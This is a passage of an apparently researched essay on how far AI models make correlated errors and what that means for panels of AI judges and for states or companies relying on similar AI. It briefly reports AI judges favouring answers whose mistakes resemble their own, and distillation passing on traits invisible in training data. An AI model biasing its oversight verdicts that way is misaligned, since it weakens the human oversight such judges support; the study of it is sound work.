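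Most of the agreement above chance is therefore between models with no known connection. In a third task, 20 models rated how well job applicants' CVs fitted vacancies, and models from the same developer were not clearly more alike than others.

A few models from different companies may be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra, from the company Writer, both missed about 22% of the test questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two, but such close agreement would be very surprising if they were unrelated. If other models have similar hidden links, the figures in the table understate how much a shared origin matters.

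### Hard questions and tempting wrong options

Random choice is a weak baseline because wrong options are seldom equally plausible. Suppose three-quarters of the models that miss a four-option question choose the same wrong option, and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two models that err independently will then choose the same wrong option 59% of the time, almost exactly the Helm average.

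Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), one of whom (Nikhil Garg) was also Kim's coauthor, later reanalysed the same leaderboards in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They used a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability and each item a difficulty, then measures the correlation that these don't explain. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so difficulty includes how tempting a wrong option is. When they let difficulty vary, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

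Jo and colleagues demonstrate a weakness in the method. It estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has learned the same falsehood, the question looks hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on Helm, those models seemed to err independently. As they added other developers' models, the correlation among OpenAI's models appeared. The reanalysis therefore can't show whether the Helm models are nearly independent or so alike that there is nothing to compare them with.

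On the HuggingFace leaderboard, which covers a wider range of models, some shared error remained. When Jo and colleagues allowed for two kinds of ability, the models fell into two clusters. The clusters seemed to follow who had made the models and what they were built from, and did not correspond to skill in particular subjects.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a rich enough set of hidden question features can make any pattern of answers look independent. This resembles Dietrich and Spiekermann's result that votes are independent once we fix all their common causes. How much correlation we attribute to the models therefore depends on which causes we hold fixed. Someone assembling a panel may be able to choose models with different training, but can't make a question easier.

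The way a test is run can also make models err alike. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the errors followed the letter rather than the content. The pattern depended mainly on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a marginal excess remained after Ali corrected for it.

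### Are models of one family more alike?

Studies disagree about whether models from the same family err more alike than models from different families. Kohli found errors only slightly more correlated within developers than between them. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no distinguishable difference between within-family and between-family correlation among their 15 models. *Hidden Clones*, which studies models that answer questions about images, assumes a higher correlation within families when it argues for counting votes family by family.

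The strongest evidence that models from the same family answer alike comes from *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares the answers of 32 models. For 21 of them, the most similar model belonged to the same family. If the 32 were split evenly among four families, chance would produce about seven such matches.

The studies may disagree largely because they measure different things. Fortuna and Bertalanič compared errors in numerical estimates, whereas the study of 32 models compared whole answers, which also reflect a developer's habits of phrasing and emphasis. Models can share those habits without sharing mistakes. Kim and colleagues found differences of 2 and 7 percentage points between models of the same and different developers, which suggests that models from the same developer do make more similar errors, but that the effect is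 usually small.

### Overlapping pretraining data

If many web pages repeat a false claim, models trained on them may all learn it. The *component-sharing hypothesis* is that models built from the same parts, including the same data, tend to fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises earlier support for it. A clean test would train several language models from scratch on text that overlaps to different degrees and compare their errors, but this would be expensive, and nobody appears to have published one.

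Some researchers infer the effect of shared data from similarities between finished models. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) finds that models from four developers make the same errors when describing the world's writing systems, and attributes this to the web text they were all trained on. The inference is plausible but weak, because the models may also have had similar post-training or learned from each other's output.

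*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and lists shared training data among the possible causes. High correlations can also arise from events that nobody could foresee, as they did for the economists who missed the 2020 slump. The study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event really had a 70% chance of happening, three perfect forecasters would all say 70%, and their errors would be identical whether or not it happened.

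The most informative experiment varies post-training while holding pretraining fixed. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) started with a version of Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained. They trained it on about a thousand instruction-following examples, 30 of which showed how to write a metaphor. None of the 30 covered the five topics they later tested, such as time and nostalgia. The model still favoured one comparison for most topics, such as a river for time.

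Fortier and colleagues then tried to change the model's favourite comparisons. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no visible effect, and the model still chose a river 48% of the time. The model adopted the sandwich comparison only after they added five to seven copies of the example. One example of a comparison that the model already favoured raised that comparison's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. They conclude that post-training reveals and amplifies a sameness that pretraining has already created.

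This is only indirect evidence that pretraining is a cause. Fortier and colleagues studied one small model at a time, so they didn't test whether models with different pretraining data prefer different metaphors. A metaphor also can't be wrong the way a factual answer can. They add that the frequency of a comparison in the pretraining text does not by itself predict whether the model will prefer it, so the mechanism is still unclear.

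### Similar post-training

Developers may use similar example answers in post-training, and similar ratings of which answers are better. To measure the effect, we need a way to compare models of unequal accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose one called CAPA:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

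Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is what we would expect from independent models of the same accuracy. κ is 0 for independent models, and it equals the correlation ρ for equally accurate models that put all their probability on one of two options.

Goel and colleagues compared pairs of similarly accurate models before and after *instruction tuning*, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. One of the models, from the Falcon family, is built on Mamba rather than the transformer architecture that most language models use.

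| Pair of models | κ before instruction tuning | κ after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer, different architectures | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Different developers, both transformers | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |
| Different developers, different architectures | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |

Instruction tuning raised the similarity between different developers' models four- to sevenfold, but part of the rise may come from how similarity is measured. Suppose two models favour the same option on every four-option question, and that option is right half the time. If each model gives its favourite a probability of 70% and the other options 10% each, the similarity measure κ is 0.33. If training raises the favourite's probability to 100%, κ rises to 1, although both models still favour the same options as before.

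Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture probably matters less than training data and fine-tuning. Their figures only partly support this, because the Mamba model was less than half as similar to other developers' models as its transformer sibling was after tuning. But this is only one Mamba model, which may differ from its sibling in other ways.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, traced the effect of post-training step by step in two models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They were pretrained differently, since Tülu 3 is based on Llama. Both then learned to imitate example answers, then to favour the higher-ranked answers in a comparison (*preference optimisation*), and finally to solve problems with checkable solutions.

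Qiu and colleagues converted the models' answers to open-ended questions into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The two models had different pretraining, but preference optimisation cut the distance between their answers by about a third, from 0.252 after the first step to 0.172. The distance was 0.164 at the end. The Allen Institute for AI developed both models, so rival companies' models may not converge as much. These distances measure how similar the answers are in meaning, not whether the models make the same errors.

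Training two models on the same data has a similar effect. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), researchers trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same 200,000 conversations and then used them as judges. Each judge's bias towards its own answers shrank, from 10.5% to 2.1% for Llama and from 2.1% to 1.1% for Qwen. One would expect this if the two had begun to write more alike. The researchers think the remaining bias may come from pretraining.

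Feedback from AI models could spread mistakes more directly. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without seeing the correct solutions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher, 51% to 41%, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. A judge will mark a wrong answer correct if it would give that answer itself. If two developers use similar judges in post-training, both may reward the same errors, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the correlation between finished models arises this way.

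### Learning from another model's answers

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. This is called *distillation*, and it can pass on the teacher's mistakes along with its skills.

An experiment that Goel and colleagues ran for another purpose suggests how large the effect is. They had small models (the teachers) label the training data for larger ones (the students) on 15 two-option tasks. They also trained the larger models on the true labels to see what those models were capable of. On test questions that both the teacher and the version trained on true labels got right, the student was right about 97% of the time. When the teacher was wrong and the version trained on true labels was right, the student was right only 72% of the time, repeating the teacher's mistake in the other 28% of cases. Not all of that 28% is imitation, because questions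 that mislead the teacher tend to be harder, and training on a different sample of data is enough to change about 11% of a model's answers.

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes distillation as a standard stage of post-training and warns that it can pass on traits that are invisible in the training data. It cites a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which this transfer worked only when teacher and student had the same base model. Hidden transfer is therefore unlikely to explain similarities between models from developers who each do their own pretraining, although a student can copy a teacher's visible answers without sharing its base model.

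How often companies train on their rivals' output is not public. It can also happen by accident, because the web now contains much AI-written text that later models may learn from. Distillation could explain why pairs such as text-unicorn and Palmyra err alike, but how much it contributes to the correlation between models in general is conjecture.

### Do more capable models converge?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. On two sets of difficult questions, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This held in all 14 subjects of one set and in most tasks of the other. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern using a different measure, as the table of agreement rates shows.

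One explanation is that there are only a few good ways to represent the world, so models become more alike as they get better at it. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024, after finding that image models' internal representations grow more similar to each other, and to those of language models, as the models become more capable. Kim and colleagues suggest that this convergence could explain their results.

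Convergence on an accurate picture of the world would explain why models agree when they are right, but not why they make the same mistakes. To explain shared mistakes by convergence, we have to suppose that models converge on something partly false, such as the world as human writing describes it. Better models would then learn the misconceptions in their sources as well as the facts. Equally accurate models also need not make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* reviews evidence that many tasks have numerous equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, although standard training methods often fail to find them.

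The trend can also arise if models only stop making the mistakes they don't share. Suppose all models make the same mistakes on 5% of questions, and each errs independently on the rest. If each model errs on 35% of the remaining questions, it is right 62% of the time, and the correlation between two models' errors is about 0.08. If better training reduces that 35% to 5%, each model is right 90% of the time and the correlation is 0.49, even though the models still share mistakes on only 5% of questions. Faults in the answer key would have the same effect as shared mistakes.

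Question difficulty might also contribute to the trend. Goel and colleagues think it does not, because they found similarity only slightly higher on the hardest questions. Jo and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every answer option and found that difficulty accounted for much more.

### Open-ended answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 AI models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as suggesting a slogan or a research idea. They examined 25 of the models in detail, collecting 50 answers from each model to each request. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked to describe an iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause,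 but mention shared data and contamination by AI-written text as possibilities.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to different requests are a poor baseline, since any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, which is close to the bottom of the range Jiang and colleagues found between models. But the original pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the effect remains. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so we don't know how much more alike the models' answers are than people's would be.

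Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the study's best-known example, a chart in which metaphors for time seem to form two groups, rivers and weavers. In the original data, 90.2% of the answers compared time to a river and only 3.3% to weaving, so the models gave one very common answer and many rare ones. Answers about time were also among the least varied of those for the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

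Whether models are growing more alike depends on what we compare. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, studied 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. When models had to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between different providers' answers fell from about 0.50 to under 0.40. On Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Patel and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of distillation, shared data and common training methods.

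Qiu and colleagues found conflicting trends in five families of open-weight models from 2024 to 2026. The distance between embeddings of whole answers fell by 10%, and the models became more alike in their use of lists and paragraphs. But when the researchers matched the answers sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6%, and differences in vocabulary grew much more. The sentence-level measure also agreed better with human ratings of whether two answers meant the same thing, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.42. Models may therefore be converging on general themes while differing in the specific points they make, and the specific points usually matter more for a panel of advisers.

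### Values

Models can also share preferences, which can be right or wrong only if the moral question has a correct answer. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compares how American and Chinese models rank 15 outcomes. The preferences of Llama, an American model, were about as close to those of the Chinese models DeepSeek (correlation 0.60) and GLM (0.58) as to those of its American rival, OpenAI's GPT (0.57). The most similar pair was GLM and Kimi, both Chinese, at 0.95.

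Comparing Hermes with Llama was meant to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, since Hermes is built on Llama's weights and differs only in its post-training. The two models had a correlation of just 0.05. If that figure is right, post-training can almost completely replace the preferences a model would otherwise have. But Hermes gave a usable answer to only 37% of the questions, and its correlation with every other model was low, so much of the difference may be noise.

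Fifteen outcomes are also very few. If we treat them as a random sample, a measured correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.85. The fifteen outcomes may leave out the subjects on which Chinese and American developers have most reason to train their models differently, such as territorial disputes or the legitimacy of a government.

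## Can a panel be designed to regain independence?

Good design can recover some of the accuracy that a panel loses to correlation, but it rarely restores independence. Adding a judge with different weaknesses makes the panel's errors less correlated. Most other methods only combine the existing verdicts more carefully, so they can't correct a mistake that all the judges make.

### Another strong judge, or a weaker and different one?

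Suppose a panel has one strong judge, whose estimates have an error variance of 1, and room for one more. If the panel adds an equally strong judge whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first judge's, the simple average of their estimates has an error variance of (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. A weaker judge with an error variance of 1.5 but independent errors is a better choice, because the average then has an error variance of (1 + 1.5)/4 = 0.625.

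Unequal weights reduce this a little further. Give the first judge, with variance σ₁², a weight of w, and the second, with variance σ₂², a weight of 1 − w. If their errors have covariance c = ρσ₁σ₂, the variance of the combination is

$$w^2\sigma_1^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_2^2+2w(1-w)c$$

This is lowest where its slope in w is zero, which gives

$$w=\frac{\sigma_2^2-c}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2c}$$

Here c is 0, so the strong judge gets a weight of 0.6 and the weaker one 0.4, and the variance falls to 0.6. No number of strong judges with a correlation of 0.8 could match that, because the variance of their average never falls below 0.8.

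The weaker judge's weight reaches zero when ρ equals σ₁/σ₂, which is 0.82 in this example. At higher correlations, the formula gives a negative weight, and the weaker judge's opinion is useful only as a clue to the stronger judge's error. Few people would trust a negative weight unless they knew the correlation very precisely.

Any independent judge deserves some weight, even a weak one. But an independent newcomer is a better choice than the second strong judge only if the newcomer's error variance is below 9. A newcomer with a variance of 1.5 can be correlated with the first judge and still be the better choice, as long as the correlation is below 0.53. If the panel takes a simple average instead, these limits fall to 2.6 and 0.45.

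Weaker judges are less useful when the panel votes yes or no. The best weight for an independent voter of competence p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). That is 2.44 for a judge who is right 92% of the time and 0.66 for one who is right 66% of the time, so it takes four of the weaker judges to overrule the stronger one. Hossain and colleagues compared frontier and small models with roughly these accuracies and found that their errors were almost uncorrelated. One small model could never overrule the frontier model, but its disagreement could show when the verdict is less reliable. If the two judges are independent, the stronger one is right 96% of the time when they agree and 86% when they don't.

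*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) studies how to choose among many correlated models. It assumes that whether a model errs depends on two normally distributed influences, one shared by all the models and one private to that model. Some error then remains however many models are added. If each model is right 80% of the time and the combined influences on any two models have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited panel is wrong on about 12% of questions.

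### Weights that allow for dependence

With more than two judges, the best weight for each judge is proportional to the sum of that judge's row in the inverse of the covariance matrix of their errors. Suppose Anna and Ben have a correlation of 0.8, Carl is independent of both, and all three are equally accurate. Anna and Ben each get 26% of the weight and Carl gets 47%, which lowers the variance from 0.51 of a single judge's variance for a simple average to 0.47. If Anna and Ben were exact copies, they would together get the same weight as Carl.

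Diebold and colleagues showed that weighting does not help if the judges are all equally accurate and equally correlated. Choosing the weights also requires knowing the judges' errors, and therefore having past questions with known answers. Even with such a record, Kohli mostly gained little by reweighting nine AI models.

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to find good weights for the judges without any known answers. Their method uses the score each judge gave each item to measure how closely each pair of judges agrees after allowing for all the others. It then separates direct links between particular judges, such as near-copies, from a few hidden factors that influence many judges. One factor should be the item's true quality, while others may be shared biases, such as a preference for long answers. Finally, it weights each judge by how strongly its scores follow the quality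 factor.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on 12 public datasets, with panels of 11 to 20 small models. On the six datasets with numerical scores, the method's error was 5% to 33% lower than that of a simple average. Their headline figure, a 26.8% reduction, is relative to a majority vote on one dataset. The simple average was already much better than the vote on that dataset, and the method reduced error by 9% relative to the average.

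The other six datasets involved classification or a choice between two answers. On five of them, one of CARE's two versions was more accurate than all the alternatives. But the better version varied by dataset, and the worse one could be less accurate than a simple majority vote. On one set of human preferences, the worse version was right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for the majority vote.

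By default, the method treats the strongest hidden factor as quality. If a preference for long answers affected the judges' scores more than quality did, the method would treat length as quality and give the most weight to the most biased judges. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice of factor against a small set of items that people have rated.

Some such outside check is necessary because the votes of the 80/20 judges look the same on ordinary and misleading questions. No way of counting those votes can raise a large panel's accuracy above 80%.

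### Judges that sometimes fail badly

A panel may also contain a judge whose scores are occasionally wildly wrong. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) gives the example of an AI judge whose garbled output a program reads as a score of zero. This happened on 0.6% of items in one of the paper's datasets and 3.4% in another, where the smallest model failed on 33%.

A single outlying score can pull an average a long way. Acharya and colleagues therefore replace the average with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. They start from the average, weight each judge by one divided by its distance from the current point, compute the weighted average, and repeat until the point stops moving. A single outlier among three judges has little influence on the result, but two bad judges out of three can still move it arbitrarily far.

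One study tested panels of three models from a pool of 13 open-weight models with 4 to 675 billion parameters, replacing some scores with bad ones. In one test, it set each part of a bad score at random to the top or bottom of its scale. When 30% of the scores were bad, a panel of three small models had a typical error of 1.18 using the geometric median and about 1.45 using the average. The largest model, with 30% of its scores also replaced, had an error of 1.55. Without added faults, the geometric median raised the error only slightly, by 0.9% in the median case and 6.4% at worst.

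These gains depend on the kind of fault. When the bad scores were all zeros, the two methods differed little. The largest gain, from an error of about 4,951 with the average to 9.2 with the geometric median, came from bad scores far outside the 0-to-4 scale, which any sensible program would reject before combining scores.

The geometric median does not make the judges more independent either. Acharya and colleagues measured how often two judges were both close to the reference score, and found correlations of 0.45 to 0.53. Three judges were therefore equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and adding a fourth brought no clear improvement. With so few effective judges, the theorem that extends their error bound to correlated panels gives no guarantee. If all the judges share a bias, the geometric median has it too.

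### Letting blocs vote first

A panel can also limit the influence of near-copies by having them vote among themselves and then cast a single vote. Guillermo Owen studied such *indirect majorities* in 1986. Suppose that nine judges each have a competence of 0.7 and that five of them belong to one family. The table shows the panel's accuracy when everybody votes directly and when the five cast one vote as a bloc.

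| | Direct vote of nine | Five judges vote first as a bloc |
|---|---|---|
| The five are exact copies | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| All nine are independent | 0.90 | 0.87 |

If five of the nine judges are copies, they always decide a direct vote, and the other four have no effect. Counting the majority of those five as a single vote gives the panel the accuracy of five independent judges. If all nine are independent, this rule lowers accuracy by only three percentage points. The loss occurs because the rule ignores the size of the majority among the five.

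Blocs matter much less if the families are of equal size. Take three families of three judges with a competence of 0.6, where the judges in each family share a success rate of 0.8 on two-thirds of questions and 0.2 on the rest. A direct vote is right 68.8% of the time, and an indirect vote, in which each family casts one vote by majority, is right 69.3% of the time. If all nine judges are independent, the direct vote is right 73.3% of the time and the indirect vote 71.6%.

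The designer also has to know which judges belong in which bloc. Grouping AI models by developer is a poor way to decide this, since the most correlated pairs in Kohli's test came from different companies. No arrangement of blocs removes errors that the families share.

### Should the judges talk to each other?

Discussion usually makes judges more alike, but it can also make them better informed. In the earlier example from Dietrich and Spiekermann's model, there are nine independent sources. If nine judges each see a different source, their majority is right about 89% of the time. If they share all their sources before voting, they all reach the same verdict, so the effective number of judges falls to one, but the verdict is right 93% of the time.

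The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as exchanging diversity between people for diversity within each person. Panels whose members already reason alike and know the same things gain little from sharing, since they have few new sources to offer each other. This may often be true of AI models trained on much the same text, unless each has searched different documents or run different tests.

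Experiments on people show that exchanging estimates does not always help. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students to estimate the same quantities several times. Students who saw one another's estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate. In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported that when no participant was more influential than the others, exchanging estimates made the group's average more accurate, because people with worse estimates revised them more. When one person was at the centre of the network, the result depended on whether that person was right.

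In these experiments the participants exchanged numbers, not the evidence behind them. Dietrich and Spiekermann's argument concerns the evidence, so the results don't refute it, but they do suggest that panel members who share only their verdicts with each other are taking a risk for little benefit.

AI panels can also reach a false consensus through discussion. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents built on a small model, Qwen3-8B, discussed medical exam questions in rounds and stopped once they agreed. They were wrong 13.4% of the time when they agreed at once, and 58.2% of the time when agreement took until the fourth round. Harder questions probably take longer to settle, so the discussion did not necessarily cause these errors. But the final agreement did hide the earlier disagreement, which was a warning sign of error.

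On three sets of questions, agreement at the end of a panel's discussion barely predicted whether its answer was right. It ranked a right answer above a wrong one 50% to 51% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Agreement in the first round did so 64% to 70% of the time, and a score based on how the consensus formed did only slightly better, at 66% to 70%. A panel that intends to talk should therefore record its members' verdicts beforehand.

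### Checking the reasoning

A panel can also examine why its members disagree. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, split each AI agent's solution into steps and merge the shared steps into a tree that branches where the solutions differ. At each branch, another model reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each alternative, then picks the one with the better reasoning. Yang and colleagues trained this auditor on examples in which the popular branch was not always right, because models without this training tend to favor the majority.

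Auditing was on average about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote across four ways of organising the agents and four sets of questions. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but some agent was right, the auditor found the right answer 65% of the time, but it also overturned 2.7% of the majority's correct answers. At these rates, auditing improves on a majority vote only if questions that just a minority gets right are more than about 4% as common as questions that the majority gets right.

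Auditing helps less when the agents are better, because there are fewer such minorities to rescue. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it gained 3.3 to 4.1 points on these problems with the weakest model and only 0.4 to 0.7 with the strongest. All of their models were small by current standards, with at most eight billion parameters. Auditing also cannot help if every agent follows the same wrong reasoning, because the tree then has no branch to examine.

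### Letting judges abstain

A panel that can decline to answer may avoid many of its mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports tests of four models from different families that answered separately. The table compares the panel's accuracy when it answered all questions with its accuracy when it answered only those on which all four agreed.

| Questions | Accuracy on all questions | Share on which all four agreed | Accuracy on those |
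|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |

On the olympiad problems, the share of questions with a wrong answer fell from 27% to 4%, but the panel left almost half of the problems unanswered. That is worthwhile if a person or a better model can handle the rest. On two harder sets of questions, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, even unanimous answers were right only 77% and 70% of the time. The paper attributes this to shared errors, though mistakes in the answer key could contribute.

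Individual judges can abstain too. In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026), judges first practise on questions with known answers, then vote only if they are confident enough that their competence exceeds one half. Suppose 25 judges have a competence of 0.75 and another 25 have a competence of 0.35. If all 50 vote, the majority is right about 73% of the time. After 19 practice questions, nearly all the good judges would vote but only about two of the bad ones would, and the majority would be right about 99% of the time.

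Karge proves that a large panel of this kind is almost certain to be right if the judges are independent, and leaves correlated votes to future work. The method removes judges who are bad in general, but it would do little about the 80/20 judges, who do well enough in practice to pass the test and then vote confidently on the misleading questions.

Training a model to abstain may not teach it to recognise those questions either. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that models trained to abstain do better largely because they answer better, not because they choose more accurately when to abstain.

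### Better evidence instead of more judges

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that reliability must come from better models or from grounding (tying answers to sources), not from consensus. The auditing results suggest this is slightly too pessimistic, because a panel can sometimes recover a right answer that the majority rejected. But better models and grounding probably do offer larger gains.

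Of the measures above, only choosing different judges makes errors less correlated. Dependence-adjusted weights, the geometric median and bloc voting reduce the influence of duplicates and faulty judges without changing what any judge believes. Abstention leaves the judges' errors as they were and passes some questions to someone else. Sharing sources and checking the reasoning give the judges better grounds for their verdicts, and can make a panel more accurate even as its members become more alike.

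Better evidence can improve a panel's accuracy more than adding any number of judges. If new sources cut the share of questions that mislead the 80/20 judges from 20% to 10%, a majority of three would be right 82% of the time. Without those sources, even an unlimited number of judges would be right only 80% of the time.

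## How many independent judges would a few AI-empowered actors make?

Five states or companies that relied heavily on similar AI would probably amount to between one and two independent judges. The estimate comes from a simple model, and nobody has measured its most important input, the weight an organisation gives its AI. Such a low number matters much less if a majority has to be right than if one member has to notice a mistake the others have missed.

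### When a state or company counts as a judge

Suppose five governments each ask whether a new AI model could help a terrorist make a dangerous virus. The question has a correct answer and each government reaches one verdict, so each counts as one judge, even if many officials and AI models contributed to its verdict. Two governments that claim the same island are not judges in this sense, unless there is a correct answer about who ought to have it.

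An actor's public position also has to reflect what it believes. A company may call its product safe because it wants to sell it, so its statement is weak evidence that the product is safe. Shared interests can also correlate verdicts. Five AI companies that assess their own models all have a reason to find them safe, and so would a sixth. Governments with opposed interests may judge each other's models more critically, though a rival may exaggerate a danger that the developer plays down.

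States and companies seldom combine their judgments by voting. Members of an international body may need a majority before they act, but a company that finds a fault in a rival's model can publish its finding alone. If any one actor could release a dangerous virus, one actor wrongly judging the release safe would be enough to cause a disaster.

### A model of blended judgment

The following model is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that each of several actors estimates the same quantity, such as how many people an epidemic would kill. Each actor's error, E, is a blend of its AI's error, A, and the error its own people would make without AI, H:

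$$E = wA + (1-w)H$$

The weight w is 0 for an actor that ignores its AI and 1 for an actor that simply adopts the AI's answer. Assume for now that the AI and the people are equally accurate, with an error variance of σ², and that the AI's errors are uncorrelated with the people's. One actor's error then has a variance of σ²[w² + (1 − w)²]. If the errors of two actors' AI have a correlation of ρ_A, and their people's errors a correlation of ρ_H, the covariance between the two actors' errors is σ²[w²ρ_A + (1 − w)²ρ_H]. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the actors:

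$$\rho = \frac{w^2\rho_A+(1-w)^2\rho_H}{w^2+(1-w)^2}$$

This is a weighted average of the two correlations. Squaring the weights favors the larger one, so at w = 0.8, ρ_A gets 94% of the total weight. With ρ_A = 0.8, ρ_H = 0.2 and w = 0.5, the actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, so five actors have an n_eff of 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7.

The table gives the effective number for five actors. The first row uses ρ_A = 0.8 and ρ_H = 0.2, and every other row changes one assumption.

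| Assumption | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors correlated at 0.8, human errors at 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| AI errors correlated at 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| All actors' AI makes identical errors | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Human errors correlated at 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Human errors correlated at −0.2 | 25 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| AI's error variance a quarter of the people's | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
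| AI's errors correlated at 0.3 with all human errors | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

At w = 0.8, only a lower correlation between the AI's errors raises the effective number of judges much above 1.3. The row with a correlation of −0.2 represents rivals whose biases almost cancel out. Without AI, five such rivals would be equivalent to 25 independent judges, but their opposed biases make almost no difference once AI supplies 80% of each judgment. Adding actors doesn't help either, since under the first row's assumptions an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.3 independent judges at w = 0.8.

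A group's effective number of judges can fall without the group becoming less accurate. Under the first row's assumptions, the variance of the five actors' average is 0.36σ² without AI and 0.30σ² at w = 0.5, because each actor's gain in accuracy from blending two sources outweighs the added correlation. The variance is lowest at w = 0.3, where it is 0.25σ², and rises to 0.55σ² by w = 0.8.

An actor that cares only about its own accuracy would choose w = 0.5, which minimises the variance of its error. Each actor therefore relies on AI more than is best for the group. This is similar to the voters in Cato and Inoue's model, who each gain by following a good leader even though the electorate as a whole does worse.

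If the AI is much more accurate than the people, relying on it is best for both the actor and the group. Suppose its error variance is a quarter of theirs. The best weight for each actor to give the AI is then 0.8, and the five actors are equivalent to only 1.3 independent judges. But the variance of their average is 0.15σ², less than half the variance for five actors without AI. Even one actor with AI, whose variance is 0.20σ², would do better than five without it.

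### How alike are the AI's errors and the people's?

The 0.8 in the first row is close to the highest correlation anyone has measured between leading models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, by Theodor Spiro, reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models. By the usual formula, that makes the three models worth 1.2 independent forecasters, although the paper gives 1.3. All three models overestimated the probability of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

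The questions came from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, and the crowd's forecasts allow a rough correction for outcomes that nobody could have foreseen. Their mean squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the three models. If no forecasts could be better than the crowd's, chance alone would contribute 0.084 to every forecaster's error. Subtracting this from the models' variances and covariances leaves a correlation of about 0.5, the figure in the table's second row. The crowd is not perfect, so chance contributes less than that, and by this reasoning the true correlation is somewhat higher. But the models saw only each question's title and background description, and their errors might be less correlated if they could search for different evidence.

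Spiro suggests that errors are much less correlated among human forecasters, typically at 0.1 to 0.3. The measurements described earlier are higher, at 0.39 for Cooke's expert panels and 0.58 to 0.84 for economists. Officials in different countries who read the same reports may be closer to the economists. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, five actors are equivalent to only 1.5 independent judges before they adopt any AI, so adopting it can reduce their independence only a little further.

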